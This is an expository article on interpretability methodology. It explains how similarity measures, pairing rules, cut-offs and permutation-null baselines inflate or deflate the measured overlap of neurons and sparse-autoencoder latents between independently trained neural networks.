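# How matching methods inflate or deflate the measured overlap of features between neural networks

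## What feature overlap between two networks is and how it is measured

Feature overlap measures how much two neural networks have learned in common. Researchers look for a counterpart to each unit of one network in the other, then report either the share of units that have a counterpart or the average similarity of the pairs. In the usual test case, the two networks have the same design and training data and differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights.

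Published measurements of feature overlap across training seeds differ widely. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, counted 1–5% of neurons as universal across five seeds of GPT-2, an early language model. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, matched about 98% of units across seeds. Both figures can be correct because the studies compared different units and used different procedures. McCann's units were latents, which a separate model called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts from a network's activity. Gurnee and colleagues correlated the activity of neurons over a large body of text and subtracted a baseline, while McCann compared the directions of weight vectors and did not subtract a baseline.

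### Neurons, latents and the universality claim

A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, one per neuron, called activations. A feature is the property of the input that a neuron, or some other unit, seems to represent. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report finding curve detectors, neurons that each activate on curves of a particular orientation, in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They also proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a group of features joined by weights. They called this claim universality and labelled it speculative. If it holds, what researchers learn from one network carries over to the next, but if it fails, they have to redo much of the detailed work for every model.

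Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four ways in which two networks can be similar. They can produce the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, hold the same information in their layers, or contain individual components that do the same job. Overlap figures mainly concern the last. Two networks could match in the other three ways and still share few units, because a layer can spread the same information over its neurons in many ways.

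Neurons are awkward units for comparing networks because many of them respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in an image classifier that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons, and the directions are only nearly perpendicular. Sharing space in this way causes little interference between features that rarely occur together. A single neuron then contributes to several features, and a second network may spread the same features across its neurons differently. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron would yield few matches even if both represented all of those features.

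SAEs are an attempt to unbundle them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the activation vector $x$ of a layer as a sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$. The encoder vector $e_i$ detects the latent in the layer's activity, and the decoder vector $d_i$ writes it back. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $b$ and $c_i$ are learned offsets. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises large activations, so that only a few latents are active on any one input. The dictionary of latents is usually much bigger than the layer. Bricken and colleagues, for example, concentrated on a run with 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. Many papers call the latents "features", which makes it easy to forget that they come from a second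 round of training with its own seed.

Comparing latents instead of neurons does not guarantee a high measured overlap. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared SAEs that were trained on the same network and differed only in their random seed. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, between 1.1% and 3.9% of latents had a mutual match, where each latent is the other's nearest neighbour. This is close to the result for GPT-2 neurons.

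### Why some matching is unavoidable

Neuron 17 in one network has no special relation to neuron 17 in another. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, an early study of the question in image classifiers, start from this point. Take a layer that computes

$$y = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $PW_{\text{in}}$, $b$ by $Pb$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}$. Because $\sigma$ treats every neuron alike, the reordering passes straight through it, and $P^{\top}P$ cancels:

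$$W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x + Pb) = W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b) = y.$$

Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output for any input. The first layer in Li and colleagues' networks has 96 units, so it has 96!, or about $10^{150}$, equivalent orderings, and which one appears depends on the seed and the course of training. For an SAE, the exact symmetries are reorderings and positive rescalings of its latents, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical treatment of such comparisons.

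Any unit-level comparison has to determine which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in the other. It begins with a similarity matrix $S$, whose entry $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between unit $i$ of network A and unit $j$ of network B, and then picks pairs from it. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) call this matching problem the permutation issue. They add that some units may have no partner, in which case a rule that pairs every unit will produce some bad pairs.

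### Correlation and cosine

One way to fill in the matrix is to run the same inputs through both networks and see whether two units are active together. For inputs $t = 1, \dots, T$, let $a_i(t)$ and $b_j(t)$ be the activations of the two units, with means $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$. The Pearson correlation is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(a_i(t)-\bar a_i\big)\big(b_j(t)-\bar b_j\big)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}.$$

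Correlation runs from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues chose it because it ignores the scale of the activations, which can vary a lot between units that do the same thing. They also checked it against mutual information, which detects any kind of dependence, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Correlation requires the activations of both units to be aligned input by input. Suppose a unit in A has activations (0, 0, 2, 4) on four tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and a unit in B has (0, 0, 1, 2). Their correlation is exactly 1, even though A's unit activates twice as strongly. Shifting B's activations by one token, to (2, 0, 0, 1), lowers the correlation to −0.09. Lan and colleagues compared only language models with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because activations from models with different tokenizers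 would not line up position by position.

The other common measure needs no inputs. It compares the weight vectors that belong to the two units, usually the decoder vectors in the case of latents:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity requires a common coordinate system, and two independently trained networks need not have one. Elhage and colleagues explain that in parts of a network where no function acts on each coordinate separately, applying an invertible matrix $M$ to the activations and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow does not change what the model computes. For example, suppose a network has two-dimensional activations and a latent with decoder vector (1, 0). If we rotate the internal coordinates by 90 degrees and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, the latent's decoder vector becomes (0, 1). The latent still activates on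 the same inputs, so the correlation between its original and new activations is 1, but the cosine similarity between its original and new decoder vectors is 0.

The cosine is undefined when the layers differ in width. For example, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two small language models in Lan and colleagues' comparison, have activation vectors of length 512 and 768. Lan and colleagues instead paired latents by activation correlation, then compared the geometry of the paired sets using measures that rotation does not change.

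### The six choices behind an overlap figure

Once the similarity matrix exists, a pairing rule assigns to each unit $i$ of A a partner $m(i)$ in B. With a cut-off $\tau$, the overlap among the $n_A$ units of A is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of units } i \text{ with } S_{i,m(i)} > \tau}{n_A}.$$

Some studies instead report the mean or median of $S_{i,m(i)}$, which needs no cut-off but measures something slightly different. Either way, the result depends on six decisions.

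1. The units: neurons or latents, which layer, and for latents the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Comparing the small dictionary with the large one would set one latent against three.
2. The similarity measure. Correlation and cosine are the usual ones, and some researchers first fit a rotation that brings one network's activations as close as possible to the other's.
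3. The probe dataset, that is, the inputs on which the networks are compared. Li and colleagues used the ImageNet validation images; language-model studies use anything from thousands of tokens to a hundred million. Cosine skips this step unless a fitted rotation brings it back in.
4. The pairing rule. Each unit of A may take its most similar unit in B, even if others have taken it already (best match), or the rule may forbid repeats (one-to-one matching), or it may keep only mutual matches.
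5. The cut-off, together with any filter that removes pairs before the count. Gurnee and colleagues used 0.5 and said plainly that no principled threshold exists. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) plots the share of matched latents over a whole range of cosine thresholds, which avoids staking the result on one of them.
6. The baseline: the overlap that the same procedure reports after the researcher has removed the relation under test. Lan and colleagues, for instance, scored random pairings of the same latents and asked whether the real pairing did better.

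The choices of similarity measure, pairing rule and cut-off interact. A cut-off of 0.5 means something different for a correlation than for a cosine, and in both cases its meaning also depends on how many candidates the pairing rule could choose from.

### What counts as too high or too low

A matching procedure inflates overlap when it reports more shared features than there are, and deflates it when it reports fewer. The true number depends on what "the same feature" means. Two units may have the same trigger, meaning they activate on the same inputs, the same direction in a shared coordinate system, or the same effect on the output. In the rotated network above, every latent keeps its trigger and effect but changes direction. Cosine similarity between the raw vectors therefore measures the overlap in direction correctly but badly underestimates the overlap in triggers.

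The true overlap between two separately trained networks is unknown, so the size of the error can't be determined from the result. Researchers can, however, construct cases where they know the answer. A network shares all its triggers with a reordered or rotated copy of itself, so a sound procedure for measuring shared triggers should give 100%. Comparing a network with a scrambled record of another's activations should give a result near zero. For real pairs, researchers usually have to infer from how the procedure works whether it overestimates or underestimates the overlap.

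### The comparison in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made an early comparison of SAE latents across networks in 2023. They trained two one-layer transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on the same text with the same settings but different seeds. They then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each transformer, using the same settings but activations from different tokens. For each latent in the first network, they found the latent in the second with the highest activation correlation. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way.

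Half the latents had a best match with a correlation of 0.72 or above. The 0.72 is a correlation, not the percentage of latents shared. Because each latent was paired with its best match, several latents in the first network could have the same partner. Bricken and colleagues suggest that where the correlation was low, the networks may have learned different features or the two SAEs may have divided the same features differently, which the correlation cannot distinguish. They also call agreement between two seeds of one architecture on one dataset the most minimal form of universality one could hope for. Their evidence for broader universality consists of resemblances, such as latents for base64 and hexadecimal text that look like neurons they had found earlier in another kind of model.

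*Towards Monosemanticity* also shows that latents with similar activations can have very different effects on a model's output. In a one-layer model, each latent has logit weights, which approximate how much it raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. One pair of latents that activate on Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 over 40,960,000 tokens but a logit-weight correlation of 0.23. Another pair, which activates on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, had an activation correlation of 0.98 and a negative logit-weight correlation.

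On a literal reading, the two latents in the second pair have the same trigger but unrelated effects. Bricken and colleagues argue against that reading. Both latents strongly promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation. Their weights for the rest of the vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens that were never likely to come next, are small and look like noise. A correlation over the entire vocabulary includes that noise, and so deflates agreement about the effect that matters. Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next, and correlated those products. These correlations agreed closely with activation correlation, so the team concluded that activation correlation was a good proxy for both senses in their one-layer models. Their argument about the full stop is convincing, but the agreement between the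 two measures is weaker support than it looks because both use the activations. Two latents that are inactive on the same tokens have products of zero there, whatever their logit weights.

Later work sometimes misreports which measure an earlier study used. McCann lists *Towards Monosemanticity* among the works that report decoder cosines in the high 0.9s as evidence of universality, but *Towards Monosemanticity* compares its two transformers by activation correlation. Decoder cosine would have made little sense there, because the decoder vectors run over the 512 neurons of each network, and the two networks' neurons come in unrelated orders.

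Part of the gap between 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons may come from the number of candidates each was compared with. Each latent had 4,096 and each neuron had 512, and the highest of 4,096 correlations tends to exceed the highest of 512 even when none of the candidates is a true counterpart.

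## How similar the best match looks by chance

*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulates a variable that is independent of all the others and shows that its largest correlation with any of them rises as their number grows. The same thing happens when a researcher searches thousands of latents for a unit's counterpart.

### The largest of many chance similarities

Take one unit in network A and $N$ unrelated candidates in network B, and compare them on $T$ independent inputs. Each correlation averages $T$ products of standardised activations. These products have mean 0 and variance 1, so for large $T$ the correlation is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{T}$. Such a variable exceeds a positive value $r$ with probability at most $e^{-Tr^2/2}$. The expected number of candidates above $r$ is therefore at most

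$$N e^{-Tr^2/2}, \qquad \text{which falls to 1 at} \qquad r^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}.$$

The highest correlation that arises by chance lies close to $r^*$ because the expected number of candidates above a given correlation drops steeply beyond that point. With 32,768 candidates, the expected number above $1.5\,r^*$ is about 0.000002.

The best cosine between random directions follows the same formula, with the number of dimensions $d$ in place of $T$. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square has an average of $1/d$, and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The two measures behave alike because a correlation is itself a cosine, as Zhang (2015) points out in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme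 Detection*. The correlation between two units is the cosine between their vectors of $T$ activations, after subtracting each vector's mean.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160m, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. For $N$ = 32,768, $2\ln N$ is about 20.8. Over 30,000 tokens, the best of that many unrelated latents has a correlation of about $\sqrt{20.8/30{,}000} \approx 0.03$. The best of that many random directions has a cosine of about $\sqrt{20.8/768} \approx 0.16$. Both figures are a little high, because $r^*$ is only the leading term. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, quote a standard correction that replaces $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ with

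$$\sqrt{2\ln N} - \frac{\ln\ln N + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}},$$

and this lowers the cosine to about 0.15.

The simple formula fails when there are very few inputs. For 20 inputs and 32,768 candidates, it gives 1.02, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. Zhang's general form, $\sqrt{1-N^{-2/(T-2)}}$, gives 0.83 for the largest absolute correlation.

The number of candidates matters much less than the number of inputs. Doubling the dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 latents raises the chance maximum by 3%, while cutting the inputs to a quarter doubles it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the latents' larger pool of candidates raises their chance maximum by 15% over that for neurons. But Bricken and colleagues had tens of millions of tokens, and with 40,960,000 independent tokens both maxima would be below 0.001. This kind of chance can't explain the gap between median correlations of 0.72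 for latents and 0.46 for neurons. The larger pool could still have raised the latents' median if correlations between units that aren't counterparts varied much more than $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is likely when many units respond to related properties of the text.

For cosines, the effect of chance depends on whether a study reports a count of matches or a mean. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts two latents as a match at a cosine of 0.7 or more, a threshold it takes from earlier work. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost never reach that, so they add almost nothing to the count. They do raise a mean cosine, because a latent with no counterpart still contributes about 0.15. The chance level would be higher if the decoder vectors occupied only part of the space. The best match among 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.44 if they were confined to 100 dimensions,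 and 0.7 if they were confined to about 32.

Chance does not seem to explain the average cosine similarity between matched latents in real SAEs. The highest similarity expected by chance rises with the size of the dictionary, but *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* shows that this average falls as the dictionary grows.

### One-to-one matching keeps most of the inflation

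One-to-one matching forbids repeats, but this removes very little of the advantage of a large pool. Suppose each network has $N$ units and the similarities are independent standard normal numbers. We can go through the units of A in any order and give each the best candidate still free. The first unit has $N$ candidates, the second has $N-1$, and a unit with $m$ candidates left gets a score of about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$.

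The logarithm makes this decline very slow. With 32,768 units, the first unit scores about 4.56 and the unit halfway down the list about 4.41. After 99% of the candidates have been taken, the next unit still scores about 3.40. The average is about 4.33, only 5% below the score when every unit can choose from all the candidates.

The best one-to-one matching must score at least as high as this greedy procedure, and at most as high as the best-match rule, which gives every unit its first choice. Both bounds grow like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ per pair, so the best one-to-one matching does too. Mordant and Segers (2020), in *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field*, proved the result with this row-by-row argument. Lifshits and Tadevosian (2021), in *Gaussian Assignment Process*, proved it again and added that the greedy matching itself reaches this growth rate.

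If the result carries over to random directions in 768 dimensions, one-to-one matching would lower the average chance cosine from about 0.164 to about 0.156. These values are approximations because the proofs assume independent entries, while the $N^2$ entries of a similarity matrix come from only $2N$ units.

### Latents that rarely activate

The normal approximation suits units that are active on many inputs. SAE latents are built to be inactive on most of them, and a single coincidence can then produce a high correlation. Suppose two latents each activate on $m$ of $T$ tokens, always with the same strength, and coincide on $k$ of them. Their correlation is

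$$\rho = \frac{k/m - m/T}{1 - m/T} \approx \frac{k}{m} \quad \text{when } m \ll T.$$

One coincidence therefore gives a correlation of about $1/m$, however many tokens the researcher collects. A larger sample only makes the coincidence less likely.

In the extreme case, every latent activates on one token. With $T$ = 30,000, a given candidate has a chance of 1 in 30,000 of activating on the same token as the latent in question, in which case the correlation is exactly 1. Among 32,768 independent candidates, the probability of at least one such match is

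$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{30{,}000}\right)^{32{,}768} \approx 0.66.$$

A perfect match thus arises by chance about two times in three, where the normal formula gives a best correlation of 0.03. The discrepancy shrinks as latents become more active:

| Tokens on which each latent activates | Candidates expected to coincide at least once | Typical best correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 (two times in three) |
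| 2 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.1 |
| 100 | about 9,300 | 0.04 to 0.05 |

Uneven activation strengths make this problem worse. A latent that activates on 100 tokens, but far more strongly on one than on the others, behaves much like a latent that activates only once. Zhang's result for correlations does not cover these cases, because it requires normally distributed values on at least one side. Zhang says that transforming the values can often make them normal, but no transformation can do this for a variable that is zero on 29,995 of 30,000 tokens.

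The other assumption, that the inputs are independent, also fails for text. Tokens in one document share a topic and often whole phrases, so a latent that activates once is likely to activate again nearby. The effective number of inputs is therefore smaller than the number of tokens. If each run of 100 tokens carried only as much information as one independent input, 30,000 tokens would count as 300, and the best chance correlation would rise from 0.03 to about 0.26. The effective number differs from latent to latent, so no single value of $T$ corrects the formula for a whole dictionary.

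### The permutation null

A researcher can avoid these assumptions by measuring the chance level on the networks' own activations. The permutation null does this by shuffling which input goes with which activation in one network, so network A's activations on token 1 might be compared with network B's on token 8,214. Each latent keeps its activation values, so a latent that activated on five tokens still does, and the relations among latents within each network stay the same. The shuffle removes only the correspondence between the networks, so any similarity the matching procedure then finds is due to chance.

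The shuffle has to account for dependence between inputs. Shuffling tokens individually breaks up the runs of activity within documents, which makes coincidences look rarer than they are and sets the baseline too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations for grouped data, which either move whole blocks or shuffle inputs only within a block. In text, moving whole documents of equal length keeps the runs intact and removes all correspondence between the networks. Shuffling within each document leaves the documents aligned, so two latents that both respond to legal writing would remain correlated. Within-document shuffling is therefore a stricter baseline for claims about individual tokens.

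### Calibrated scores for whole layers

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks represent the world more and more alike as they grow, even if one processes images and the other text. Their evidence was similarity scores for whole layers, computed without pairing units. Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a permutation null and showed that these scores rise with the width of the layers and with the number of layers a researcher searches, even when the networks are unrelated.

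The effect of width appears in centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the spectral measures, which summarise the covariances between two layers. In its linear form it is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert C_{XY}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert C_{XX}\rVert_F\,\lVert C_{YY}\rVert_F},$$

where $C_{XY}$ contains the covariances between the neurons of the two layers, $C_{XX}$ and $C_{YY}$ contain those within each layer, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squared entries. Suppose both layers have $d$ uncorrelated neurons with variance 1, and the researcher measures them on $n$ inputs. If the layers are unrelated, each of the $d^2$ squared covariances in the numerator still averages $1/(n-1)$, so their sum is about $d^2/n$. The denominator is about $d$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. The chance level is therefore of order $d/n$, though it must level off for wide layers because CKA can't exceed 1. Not every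 spectral measure follows this rule, and Gröger and colleagues note that scores built on canonical correlations behave differently.

Width also inflates the score when the layers share a signal. Gröger and colleagues construct two such layers with a true CKA of $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the signal's strength. With the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen, whatever the value of $\rho$.

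A second kind of score compares neighbourhoods. For each of $n$ inputs, the researcher finds the $k$ other inputs with the most similar activations in one layer, does the same in the other layer, and records the fraction that the two lists share. If the layers are unrelated, each list is a random choice of $k$ from the other $n-1$ inputs, so the lists share $k^2/(n-1)$ members on average, or a fraction of $k/(n-1)$. This chance level does not depend on the width of either layer. With 1,024 inputs and 10 neighbours, it is about 1%.

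The number of layers matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With $M$ layer pairs, Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum for unrelated networks by

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ limits how far individual scores stray above it, and $C$ is a constant. The bound holds even if the layer pairs are not independent. It is the same slow growth as in the search for a matching unit, with layer pairs as the candidates. Two networks with 128 layers each have 16,384 pairs and two with 2 layers each have 4, so the second term is about 2.6 times as large for the deeper networks.

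Their calibration corrects for both effects:

1. Compute the score exactly as the study will report it. If the study reports the maximum over layer pairs, compute that maximum.
2. Keep network A's activations fixed and shuffle the inputs of network B, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Compute the reported score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle $K$ times. Put the $K$ shuffled scores and the real one in ascending order, and take the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the critical value $c$. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha$ = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
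4. Calculate a p-value: one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, divided by $K+1$.
5. Rescale the real score $s$ to $\max\big((s-c)/(s_{\max}-c),\,0\big)$, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.

A score at or below the critical value becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. For example, if the real score is 0.40 and the critical value is 0.25, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20. The order of the steps matters because, in simulations with unrelated networks, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave scores that rose with depth.

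Gröger and colleagues then applied the calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 matched images and texts. Before calibration, CKA rose with model size, as in earlier work, but afterwards it showed no systematic rise. The correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score that first rotates one layer onto the other. It stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another, but find little evidence of convergence on the overall geometry.

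*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes that conclusion. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so the comparison changes two things at once. To separate them, the paper introduces a global score that also ignores distances. The method joins all the inputs in each layer into the tree with the shortest total length, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

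With 500 shuffles per model pair, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both neighbour overlap and tree overlap. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the layers. Under a moderate penalty, the calibrated scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Any such penalty lowers a score, but the rise with model capability also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. The similarity that remains after calibration therefore seems to be in which inputs the models group together, both nearby and across the data set. Neither paper tested whether individual units match.

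### Repeating the whole selection

A null baseline for unit matching must repeat every step that could have favoured high scores. After shuffling the inputs, the researcher has to recompute the similarity matrix, rerun the pairing rule, and apply the same filters and cut-off. Any fitting step must be repeated too, because a procedure with more freedom to fit has a higher chance level. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* reports that a variable can correlate very highly with the best combination of four irrelevant ones, and *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of such maximum correlations to guard against false discoveries.

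A baseline of random pairings doesn't account for the selection of the best matches. In unrelated networks, random pairs have an average correlation close to zero, while the best matches have a positive average, so they beat the baseline even when the networks share no features. Lan and colleagues used random pairings but partly avoided this problem by choosing pairs on activation correlation and scoring them on the geometry of their weight vectors. The problem would have been much worse if they had scored the pairs on the same correlations they used to choose them.

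Shuffling the wrong thing can also make a baseline useless. In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose comparing language models each trained on a single language. They would run translations of the same sentences through two models, correlate the SAE latents, pair them one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, and report the pairs' mean correlation. Their first baseline shuffles the columns of one model's activation matrix before matching, where each column holds one latent's activations.

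If the researcher then reruns the matching, the score can't change. Shuffling the columns only renumbers the latents. Let $C$ be the correlation matrix and let $q$ be the renumbering, so that column $j$ of the shuffled matrix is column $q(j)$ of the original. Then

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i C_{i,\,q(\pi(i))} = \max_{\pi'}\sum_i C_{i,\,\pi'(i)},$$

because $q$ followed by every possible matching $\pi$ gives every possible matching once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the same total as before, and the improvement over the baseline is exactly zero even for two identical networks. If the researcher instead keeps the old matching, or pairs latents by their position in the shuffled list, the result is a random pairing, which leaves out the selection.

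Zhou and Salhan's second baseline shuffles the sentences, which makes it a proper permutation null if the matching is done after the shuffle. Such a null would matter in a study of this kind because, with 1,000 sentences and 4,096 latents, for example, the normal formula gives a best chance correlation of about 0.13. Their third baseline matches a model to a copy of itself with the latents in a different order. This should give a perfect score, so it tests whether the algorithm works but does not measure chance similarity. The three-page paper presents a plan without results. The phrase "before matching" suggests that they intended to rerun the matching after shuffling the columns, but it is unclear from the paper which version they ran, if any.

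### What beating the permutation null establishes

The permutation null removes every effect of the shared inputs at once. Both networks receive the same token at each position in the real comparison, but different tokens in the shuffled one. Two units that respond to anything the inputs have in common will therefore score above the null, whether or not they represent the same feature.

Suppose a latent in A activates on full stops and a latent in B on all punctuation. In a text of 30,000 tokens with 3,000 punctuation marks, 1,500 of them full stops, their correlation is about 0.69. Shuffling the tokens reduces it to around zero, and for latents this active the best of 32,768 candidates would reach only about 0.03. The pair passes the test easily, although half of the activations of the latent in B fall on tokens where the latent in A is inactive. Many units can be correlated in this way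 because the identity of the current token is a common cause of their activations.

Collecting more data does not help, because the chance level falls towards zero while the correlation between the two latents stays at 0.69. With millions of tokens, almost any shared response to the text will be statistically significant. A correlation above the permutation null shows that both networks respond to the same input, which is a much weaker claim than saying they have learned the same features.

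## Best match, one-to-one match and mutual match

The three common pairing rules select different entries of the similarity matrix:

1. Under the best-match rule, each unit $i$ of network A takes its most similar unit in B, $m(i) = \arg\max_j S_{ij}$, and several units may take the same one.
2. One-to-one matching gives every unit a different partner and maximises the total similarity, $\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}$, over all such pairings $\pi$. The Hungarian algorithm finds the maximum without trying every pairing.
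3. The mutual rule keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's most similar unit. All other units stay unmatched.

Suppose two networks have three units each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Starting from A, the best-match rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. Starting from B, it pairs B1 and B2 with A1, and B3 with A3. One-to-one matching can pair B1 with only one feature. If B1 is paired with A1, A2 is left with a similarity of 0.10 and the total is at most 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.60. If B1 is paired with A2, A1 can be paired with B2 and the total is 0.20 + 0.85 + 0.60 = 1.65. The algorithm selects the second option because its total is higher, even though this separates A1 and B1, the most similar pair in the table. The mutual rule pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with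 B3.

| Rule | Pairs | Mean similarity | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match from A | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.78 | 2 of 3 |
| Best match from B | B1–A1, B2–A1, B3–A3 | 0.57 | 1 of 3 |
| One-to-one | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.55 | 1 of 3 |
| Mutual | A1–B1, A3–B3 | 0.75 | 1 of 2 pairs, or 1 of 3 units |

The best-match rule pairs each unit in network A with the most similar unit in the other network, so the share of A's units above any similarity cut-off is at least as high as under the other two rules. The mean similarity under the mutual rule can be higher or lower than under best match, because it leaves out units without a mutual match.

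### How the best-match rule inflates overlap

B1 is a hub in this example because it is the best match for two of A's three units, so its resemblance to A counts twice. In an extreme case, A might have 1,000 latents that all respond to much the same thing, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the same latent in B. If B's other 999 latents resemble nothing in A, the overlap at a cut-off of 0.7 is 100% when matching A's latents to B's and 0.1% when matching B's to A's. A best-match figure is hard to interpret unless the study reports both directions, or at least the number of distinct partners.

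Some units of A will share a best match in B even when the networks are unrelated. If each network has $N$ units and each unit of A is effectively matched to a random unit of B, a given unit of B has a $(1-1/N)^N \approx 0.37$ chance of having no match, so only about 63% of B's units would appear among the matches. With 32,768 latents in each network, the largest hub in B would typically be the match for seven or eight latents in A. Much larger hubs would suggest that A has many similar latents, or that some latents in B resemble almost all of A's.

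The direction of matching matters most when the networks differ in size. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates this with three small networks. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common. Z has six units, including a perfect counterpart for each unit of X and Y. The mean best-match similarity is 0 between X and Y, but 1 from X to Z and 1 from Y to Z. From Z to X it is only 0.5, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in X. Matching from a smaller network to a wide one therefore tends to give a high score whatever the smaller network contains. Khosla and Williams point out that one-to-one matching has a similar bias if every unit of the smaller network must have a partner but units of the larger one may go unused.

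### How one-to-one matching deflates overlap

Li and colleagues applied both rules to image classifiers. They trained four networks based on AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional design, from different seeds, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. Most first-layer units, especially those with the highest correlations, had the same partner under best match and one-to-one matching. The best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Where the two partners differed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation.

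Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. One network might use six filters for human faces and the other five. One-to-one matching can pair five of the six well, but must pair the sixth with an almost unrelated filter. If the good pairs have a correlation of 0.9 and the leftover pair 0.1, the mean for the six filters is 0.77, compared with 0.9 under the best-match rule.

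The face filters are hypothetical, but Li and colleagues found similar cases when they grouped units by correlation. In the second layer, four units in one network and three in the other responded to green objects. In another group, three units in each network responded to red and magenta objects. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show how much of the drop comes from unequal groups.

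Leftovers probably don't explain all the poor matches. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. If these figures refer to each unit's best match, as the wording suggests, no other pairing rule could lower them.

When A has more units than B, one-to-one matching can pair at most $n_B$ of A's $n_A$ units, so the overlap among A's units can't exceed $n_B/n_A$. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents compared with one of 32,768, the limit is 25%, even if every latent in the larger dictionary has a close counterpart in the smaller one.

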